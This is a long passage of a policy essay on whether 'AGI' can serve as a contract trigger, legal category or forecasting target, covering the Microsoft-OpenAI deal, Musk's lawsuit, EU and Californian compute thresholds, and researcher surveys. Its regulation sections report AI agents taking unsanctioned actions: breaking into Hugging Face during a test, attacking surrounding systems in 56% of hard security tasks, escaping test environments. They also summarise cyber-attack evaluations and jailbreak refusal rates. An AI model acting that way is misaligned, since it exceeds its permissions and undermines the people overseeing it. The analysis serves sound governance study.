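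The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took its phrase about technology progress to mean the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way. This interpretation is almost certainly right for the payments, which were the main issue the panel still had to decide.

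Anyone can verify a date, so neither company can gain by threatening to dispute it. Fixed dates also remove uncertainty about how long payments will last. If OpenAI paid Microsoft $5 billion a year and a panel was equally likely to end the payments after two years or after eight, Microsoft would receive either $10 billion or $40 billion, an average of $25 billion. Five guaranteed years of payments would also come to $25 billion, and both companies could plan around them. OpenAI said that the amendment gave the companies "greater predictability".

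The sums are large, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much depended on the AGI clause. Ámbito reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its deals with OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue. This includes cloud services and revenue-share payments, and the split isn't public. According to leaked documents, net revenue-share payments were $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. Press reports say OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but neither company has confirmed that publicly.

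The companies may have renegotiated for reasons other than the difficulty of defining AGI, so their new deal doesn't prove that AGI can't work as a contractual trigger. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and that Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The analysts Foley consulted pointed to regulators' concerns about customer lock-in and to a general move towards using several suppliers. The companies may have removed the AGI clause mainly because they were already rewriting the terms around it.

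In that dispute, OpenAI negotiated rather than declare AGI, even though verified AGI would have ended the exclusivity it wanted to escape under the October terms. It won the freedom to sell through any cloud, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share (20%, according to The Information) of Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI models. OpenAI presumably thought that a declaration would fail, take too long or do too much damage. If so, its right to declare AGI did little to help it get out of the terms that depended on AGI.

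The companies had used other capability triggers. The October agreement let OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met "requisite capability criteria". It also limited the computing power for any AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. Computing power is much easier to measure than general intelligence. It is unclear from the April announcement whether these conditions survived, so we can't conclude from it that the companies gave up on capability triggers altogether.

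OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon may contain another AGI trigger. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion first and up to $35 billion later. During the negotiations, The Information reported that the second payment might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). According to GeekWire's review of the final filings, Amazon must make the second payment if OpenAI goes public. The filings also require Amazon to pay within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the definition of that event is blacked out.

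Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone was not AGI. His statement doesn't quite rule out AGI, because this milestone would start a payment rather than stop a deal. The contract limits the risk from this uncertainty. The commitment expires at the end of 2028, damages are capped, and both companies waived a jury trial, so a judge would decide any dispute that went to trial.

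Dates worked for Microsoft and OpenAI because the companies were mainly dividing money. Dates work poorly when a trigger is meant to protect someone from what a system can do, since a dangerous system may arrive before or after the chosen year. The 2019 clause was partly protective, because it kept AGI outside a commercial partner's licence. The companies had largely abandoned that purpose by October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, his opinion could no longer affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

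### The promise to stop competing

A commitment in OpenAI's Charter still depends on AGI. The Charter expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but the Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

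This trigger has an advantage over those in the Microsoft contracts because it takes effect before AGI arrives, when helping a more careful rival could still make a difference. But it is even harder to verify, because it depends on a forecast. If OpenAI gave a rival a 40% chance of building AGI within two years and the rival succeeded, that wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 40% chance happen often. Someone would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and the Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to do it.

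The incentives are the reverse of those in the Microsoft deal, where OpenAI stood to gain from declaring its own AGI and a vague definition could tempt it to declare too early. Here OpenAI would lose by declaring that a rival was close, because it would have to stop competing. G in the earlier formula is negative, and the vaguer the condition, the easier it is for OpenAI to avoid ever finding that a rival has met it.

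On at least one occasion, people could have argued that the condition in OpenAI's promise had been met, if they believed Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" forecast and considered Anthropic safety-conscious. OpenAI could reply that it didn't share the forecast, that Amodei was describing something other than AGI, or that its own models were just as close to AGI. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise.

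A loose claim to have built AGI could also release OpenAI from the commitment, which therefore gives rivals and the public little protection. The commitment applies only if another project gets close first. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman personally believes, no rival can still do so "before we do". His opinion is not a company declaration.

The Charter could be more useful if OpenAI named an outside body to make the forecast and defined AGI by published tests. Those tests might be imperfect, but people could then see whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. For now, the clause is better evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2018 than of what it will do.

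### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried hardest to have a court apply the term AGI, though he was not a party to the Microsoft contract. He sued OpenAI in early 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its founding mission by working for Microsoft's commercial benefit. His more specific argument, based on the contract's AGI clause, was that if OpenAI had already built AGI, Microsoft's licence didn't cover it.

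In his complaint against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore "expressly outside the scope" of a licence that Microsoft had obtained in September 2020, The Decoder reports. He made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. He asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

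Musk's complaint relied partly on GPT-4 being better at reasoning than the average person, which was a weak basis for calling it AGI. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4 did poorly on GAIA, a test of practical questions for AI assistants, and the model later fell far short of AGI on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues devised. But Musk could have found a definition broad enough to include GPT-4, and a judge would have needed a reason to choose another.

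Musk withdrew the first case in June 2024, before a court ruled on that request, and sued again in federal court that August. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces part of a complaint in which he asked for a similar ruling on GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's "other next generation" language models. The defendants denied that any of these models was AGI.

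By the time the case reached trial in spring 2026, the main dispute was about money and control. Musk wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". That explained why he had resisted giving Musk more power, but it didn't require anyone to define AGI.

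On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to a Chinese legal analysis, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the jurors first had to decide whether the time limit barred his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI. They found that it barred both, so under the verdict form's instructions they were not to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers formally adopted the verdict two days later. She had already said that the evidence for the jury's finding was so substantial that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

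The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI, or whether OpenAI or Musk was right about what the term means. No court is known to have decided what AGI means in any other case. A judge interpreting a contract asks what the parties agreed, so even if Musk had won a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI under Microsoft's licence, it would not have bound a laboratory, a regulator or another company with a different contract.

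Musk has said he intends to appeal, but he had not done so when Mondaq published its analysis, after 10 August. The remaining claims were still proceeding at that time, alongside court-ordered mediation. They concern competition, including whether OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing rivals and whether its exclusive arrangements with Microsoft shut out companies such as Musk's xAI. A court can decide these claims by examining markets and contracts, without deciding whether anyone has built AGI.

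## Whether regulation needs a definition of AGI

The judge hearing Musk's remaining claims can examine markets and contracts that already exist. Legislators have a harder job, because their wording determines which future systems a law will cover. The European Union and California have both passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI models, and both laws use a category other than AGI.

### Rules and standards

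Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content the legislature fixes in advance, and standards, whose content a court or regulator decides when judging what someone has done. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually take more work to write but standards usually take more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would call careful and the court then has to decide. People are also more likely to do what a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires.

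The number of cases therefore matters. Let W be the cost of writing a rule, r the cost of applying it to one AI model, and s the cost of judging one model under a standard. If writing the standard costs almost nothing, the rule is cheaper when the number of models n satisfies:

W + n × r < n × s, or n > W / (s − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed legal test for AGI costs €20 million to write and €1 million to apply to each model. Without the test, arguing over each model would cost €3 million in legal and expert fees. The test would save €2 million per model and recover the cost of writing it after ten models.

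Fast change favours a standard, because those ten models have to arrive before the test goes out of date. If four models a year needed a ruling, a test that lasted five years would cover twenty of them and be worth writing. One that lasted two years would cover only eight. Two years is a realistic lifetime for a test of AI. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. (Their report is from RAND, an American research organisation, and language models wrote most of the first draft.)

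A standard is also the better choice for rare events if one counts only the cost of reaching decisions. But a court usually applies a standard after the harm, when it can order the party at fault to pay compensation. Compensation does little good after a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, and the developer may not have the money. The rarer and more irreversible the harm, the stronger the case for duties that apply beforehand, even if somebody has to keep rewriting them.

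A statute that copied the definition in OpenAI's Charter would look like a rule but work as a standard, for the same reasons that the definition would be hard to enforce in a contract. The ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to a rule, but a regulator would have to run dozens of tests on every candidate system. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions, so a rule can be very simple. Legislators have found a simple rule for AI based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

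### "Significant generality" in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models". *Recital 97*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the law should define them clearly "to enable legal certainty". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the definition covers models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products.

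This definition does not compare the model with people. In that respect it is closer to Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula than to most later definitions of AGI. It is also easy to meet. Another recital says that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) should count if their developers trained them on a large amount of data in the usual way. A model of that size is small by current standards and would not meet almost any definition of AGI in current use.

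"Significant" and "competently" are still matters of judgement. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, tried to make them easier to apply in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines state that it is "not feasible" to list the capabilities a model must have. Instead, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

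Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of data into one number. For language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission considers this amount of compute typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data.

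The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times the threshold amount of compute. Neither is a model that only plays chess, forecasts the weather or composes songs. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold still counts because it is broad and competent. The EU therefore uses the compute threshold for ordinary cases and judges unusual ones by what the model can do. The guidelines don't bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

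The threshold also reflects a view about who should carry legal duties. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because several of the smaller models among its examples came from universities and research charities. It decided these models were not typical of those the law should cover.

### The 10^25 presumption

The developer of a general-purpose model has fairly light duties, such as documenting how it built the model and having a policy on copyright. Heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

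This is only a presumption, which the developer can contest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk for another reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a long dispute does not delay them. The duties include testing the model against deliberate attacks, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines.

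"High impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as those models improve. If the best models one day far surpassed people, a model only as capable as a person might no longer qualify on its abilities, though the Commission could still designate it for its impact. A definition of AGI based on human ability wouldn't change as models improved.

The compute figure has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed until someone changes it. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the threshold. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. A threshold that covers only the largest models today would in three years cover any model trained with more than a sixty-fourth of the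 compute that the largest models then use. The presumption would miss some dangerous models and include many ordinary ones. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still gives 10^25.

### One model under two laws

By the formula, training a language model with 500 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies to "frontier models", which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model that others can build on.

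| | EU AI Act | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | 10^26 operations for a frontier model |
| The model's compute | 500 times the lower threshold, 5 times the higher one | Half the threshold |
| Result | General-purpose, with systemic risk unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise | Not a frontier model |

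The same model is among the most strictly regulated in Europe but falls outside the Californian category. If the company trained it on slightly more than twice as much data, both laws would cover it. If the company instead used the same compute to train a weather-forecasting model, the EU would not treat that model as general-purpose.

The company can work out these answers before it buys any chips by multiplying two planned numbers, though the answers may look arbitrary. Another business that wants to adapt the model can also work out its position in advance, because the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the changes take more than a third of the original compute, which is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP here. By contrast, nobody could say in advance whether the finished model would match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities.

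The two jurisdictions disagree about how much compute should bring a model under regulation. A shared definition of AGI wouldn't remove that disagreement, because each could still decide to regulate models well short of AGI and set a different compute threshold.

### Whether the model is the right thing to regulate

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that both laws regulate the wrong thing. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts, screen job applicants and produce computer code. The stories raise questions about suitable content, the contracts about confidentiality and invented citations, the job applications about discrimination, and the code about security. These uses have no common harm that a law could aim to prevent. They share the model's technical properties, such as size and compute, which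 are easy to measure but poor indicators of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues expect the resulting laws to be broad and shallow, and recommend regulating uses and impacts instead.

The same criticism applies even more strongly to AGI as a legal category. If a model were found to be AGI, a regulator would know that it could probably do all four jobs, but not which safeguards an employer or a law firm needed.

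Wang and colleagues also show that a bad definition of AI can undermine a law that has nothing to do with AGI. New Mexico's bill HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, then required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind each output. This requirement makes sense for a credit score, which depends on a known list of facts about the applicant, but makes little sense for a chatbot trained on much of the internet. New York's A6453-B defined AI in terms of predictions and decisions, although some of its provisions were plainly about the theft of generative models.

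Regulating how AI is used works less well when a model causes harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no customer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions over ten evaluation runs. They argue that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every product built on it inherits them, so a government that examines only products may do so too late. Rules on uses can protect job applicants and readers, but somebody also has to be responsible for the model itself.

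### What twenty jurisdictions have defined

Schwab and colleagues examined whether and how twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, define general-purpose AI. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals as of 30 July 2026. Of these, 42 contained a total of 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. The other 59, or 58%, are meant to influence these systems but don't define them.

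Definitions would matter most in binding instruments, but these are less likely to include them. Five of the 20 binding instruments (25%) define the class of AI they apply to, compared with 37 of the 81 (46%) that are non-binding or not yet law.

Most of the definitions also omit generality. Schwab and colleagues checked each one for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced capability, and high potential impact. More than two thirds don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Eighteen include none of the six features, because they describe generative AI by the text or images it produces. None of the six involves a comparison with people, so even a definition with all six would fall well short of defining AGI.

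In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that have a definition, a company is covered if its model fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger and let officials designate a model. They are also the only two in the sample with binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risks.

Some regulation can do without a definition of AGI. A ban on fake sexual images of real people needs to define the images, but not the kind of software that made them. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. But the 58% doesn't prove that regulation in general can do without definitions, because much of it consists of advice that nobody has to follow, which can be vague. The survey records what documents require on paper, so it can't show whether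 the ones without definitions work worse. Its six features also come partly from the EU's own Act, which makes it less impressive that only the EU has all six. The survey does show that governments can write a great deal about powerful AI without settling what general intelligence is.

A law can also cover a new kind of system without naming it. "AI agent" has no legal definition in the EU, and people use the term loosely. The European Commission still concludes that the Act covers agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an "AI system". The same reasoning would apply to most things that people might call AGI, so a company couldn't avoid its duties by claiming that its product was more than an AI system.

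A law that uses a fashionable word without defining it can become unclear when people start using the word differently. Suppose Congress had passed strict controls on "superintelligence", without defining the term, before President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Lawyers could now argue that the law covered every chatbot in a government office. Their opponents would reply that Congress had meant a machine far beyond human ability, in which case the law might cover nothing yet. The order would not have changed the meaning of a law that applied above 10^26 operations.

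### Thresholds for one danger at a time

Regulators can also set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, regardless of how general a system is. The EU takes a version of this approach in its code of practice for general-purpose models, whose list of systemic risks includes major accidents, loss of human control and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues note that the code binds only the companies that sign it. Most of the experience with such thresholds comes from AI companies' own safety policies.

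OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. For cybersecurity it has a "High" level and a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that a model is High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

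- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also gained full administrator rights on a well-protected operating system and broke out of a well-protected browser, taking control of the computer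 when someone opened a web file.

The consequences were also specific. OpenAI delayed the release and planned to make the model widely available but limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission.

OpenAI's announcement never mentions AGI, and OpenAI didn't need to settle whether it had built AGI to make any of these decisions. If the restrictions had depended on a finding of AGI, OpenAI would have had no generally accepted test for when to apply them. Such a finding would also have been a poor guide to what to restrict, because the dangerous skills were different from the ones most customers wanted.

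Those skills are not perfectly separated, so a narrow trigger can still inconvenience people who have nothing to do with the danger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, for misuse and pause or stop it.

The threshold is also only a company policy. OpenAI wrote it, ran the evaluation and decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the rest. The public, as well as OpenAI, should have a say in whether that is good enough for a model at the Critical level, and a law could give the decision to someone other than OpenAI.

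### "We cannot rule out"

Replacing AGI with a single capability narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. The Critical level still depends on how people interpret words such as "many", "critical" and "novel". The expert-led work that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system, which are important but hardly "many" systems, though OpenAI may well have more evidence than it published. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to meet.

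On 7 August, three and a half weeks before the decision, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the networks and tools the model could use, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent.

It was sensible to act before the answer was certain, because ruling out a rare ability takes a lot of testing. Suppose a model would succeed at an attack in 5% of attempts. If evaluators tried it 20 times, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that they never saw it succeed. They would need about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker who could try thousands of times would almost certainly succeed.

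But "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or of 60%, and the reader can't tell which. What a company can truthfully report also depends on how much it has tested its model. A company that had barely tested its model couldn't rule out anything, while another might stop looking early and report that it had found no evidence of danger. A law that used this wording would have to specify how much testing was enough and what probability was low enough to ignore. If missing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%.

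Another way to deal with the uncertainty is to assume that a model has the capabilities in question until its developer shows otherwise. OpenAI had already said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. The EU's presumption works similarly, since the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. In both cases someone still has to judge what the model can do, but the precautions are in place in the meantime.

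This remaining vagueness is less of a problem than vagueness about AGI. Security experts who disagree about Astra can argue over how many systems it can break into and how much help it needed, and they can run the test again. But two people may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because they mean different things by the term.

### What a list of dangers can miss

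Separate thresholds have a more serious weakness, which is that abilities can be dangerous together when none is alarming alone. Imagine an attack with four stages: finding a flaw, writing the code, deceiving an employee and hiding the evidence. A regulator sets the threshold at an 80% success rate for each skill. One model succeeds 70% of the time at every stage, and another succeeds 85% of the time at finding flaws but only 10% at each of the rest. (The figures are invented, and I assume that success at one stage doesn't affect the next.)

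| | Thresholds crossed | Chance of completing the attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% at all four stages | None | 24% |
| 85% at one stage, 10% at the other three | One | Less than 0.1% |

The regulator would restrict the second model and let the first one through. Restricting the second might still be justified, because a skilled criminal who could do the other three stages would succeed 85% of the time with its help. But the first model is more balanced, so its user wouldn't need those skills. This is the best argument for some general category in the law, and it relates to the idea that a rising minimum level can warn of danger.

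Evaluators can catch some combinations by testing the whole attack, as in the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level, but only for attacks somebody has thought of. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI developed a test of whether a model given a very hard security task will attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards turned off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and Sol only High. A threshold based on ability alone would therefore have treated Astra as the greater risk, although Sol was more likely to misbehave in this test.

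A general category gives someone a duty to look for dangers that aren't yet on a list. In the EU, a developer whose model has systemic risk must assess "possible systemic risks" from its development and use, whether or not a regulator has named them. The category should therefore be easy to check and take effect early. A category based on compute meets both requirements, despite its faults. A definition of AGI based on matching people in every ability would be hard to check and would take effect late, since a model could reach 70% at all four stages of an attack long before it met that definition.

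Current laws don't fully solve the problem of combinations either. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU by Gomez and colleagues, who found that the rules don't require near misses to be reported and have no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Ten minor escapes from a test environment might therefore never be reported to a regulator as a pattern. Legislators could close that gap without defining AGI by requiring developers to report repeated incidents of the same kind.

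## Whether AGI definitions help governments plan

Incident-reporting rules apply to existing systems, but governments also have to plan for systems that nobody has built, and for that they depend on forecasts. A finance ministry that expects machines to be capable of all human work by the 2040s has reason to rethink pensions and taxes now, while one that expects this in the 2110s can leave that to later governments. Both dates come from the same survey of AI researchers, who answered differently depending on how the question described human-level AI.

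### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Different random groups received different questions about human-level AI.

One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of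 full automation by 2116.

Full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up any job, such as a surgeon's. Yet the surveyed researchers put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues write that, if the two terms refer to the same event, the difference "would seem to be a framing effect", meaning that the way the question was asked changed the answers.

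They don't claim to know the cause, and they list other possibilities. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made them more cautious about the rest. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

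That last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues warn readers about this kind of confusion in their RAND forecasting report, which language models drafted under human review, but they make it themselves. They describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. In another chapter, they attach the survey's HLMI date to an older definition about "most human professions" and "a typical human".

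The statistical method may also exaggerate the gap. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. When opinion is divided, a small shift can move the 50% date a long way. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that machines will reach the milestone by 2050, and the other 45% are sure that it will take until 2150. The average passes 50% by 2050. If 10% of all respondents switch from the first group to the second, it doesn't pass 50% until 2150. In the actual survey, half of the respondents also gave probabilities only for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their contribution to the 2116 figure comes from extending their curves far beyond those dates.

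The forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. For a government that wants to be ready in case AI arrives early, the wording therefore changes the forecast date by ten years rather than 69.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers in the first round expected full automation to take 122 years. The latest results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey:

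| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier between the last two rounds, after a year of AI progress. In the 2024 round, forecasts differed by 56 years depending on the question. AI Impacts still can't fully explain that difference.

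The new figures come from only 10% of the researchers invited in December 2024. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate GPT-5 and Astra.

Forecasts based on the same definition can still differ depending on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. People asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. A government that plans around the resulting date, 2047, is relying on a compromise between the two methods.

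### Questions that someone can score

Forecasts are more useful to a government that can find out which forecasters are usually right. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a good forecaster builds a record that others can check.

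The best argument for a precise definition of AGI in government planning is that nobody can score a forecast until someone decides whether the event has happened. If one adviser gave AGI an 80% chance by September 2026 and another gave it 5%, a government could not tell from Brockman's and Huang's announcements which adviser to trust next time. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found expert predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

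Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has tried to solve the problem with fixed criteria. It runs one question about "weakly general" AI and a stricter one about the first general AI system. In each case, a single system has to pass every test:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test whose judges actively try to unmask the machine |
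| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of common-sense reading, and the 75th percentile in maths on the SAT, an American university entrance exam | 90% on average across a large set of exam subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | 90% on a set of programming problems, and assembling a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |
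| Median date in late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

These criteria let strangers agree on whether the event has happened, but they can exclude very capable systems. The weaker question requires a system that has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Companies train their models on much of the internet, so a model that solves research problems in mathematics could be disqualified for having seen too many exams. The stricter question is a problem for security planners because an AI that could shut down a power grid wouldn't count until it could also direct a robot to build the Ferrari.

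Criteria can also be narrower than what a planner cares about. Sarma and colleagues argue that any question with verifiable criteria has to be narrower than AGI as most people understand it. Since narrower targets are easier to reach, they think the dates on forecasting sites are probably too early for AGI in the broader sense.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a much more demanding definition for its 2026 panel. An AI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record on earlier questions, in 2047.

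Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thinks has an 80% chance of happening. Anyone who reads 2050 as the year with an even chance of AGI is therefore mistaken. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

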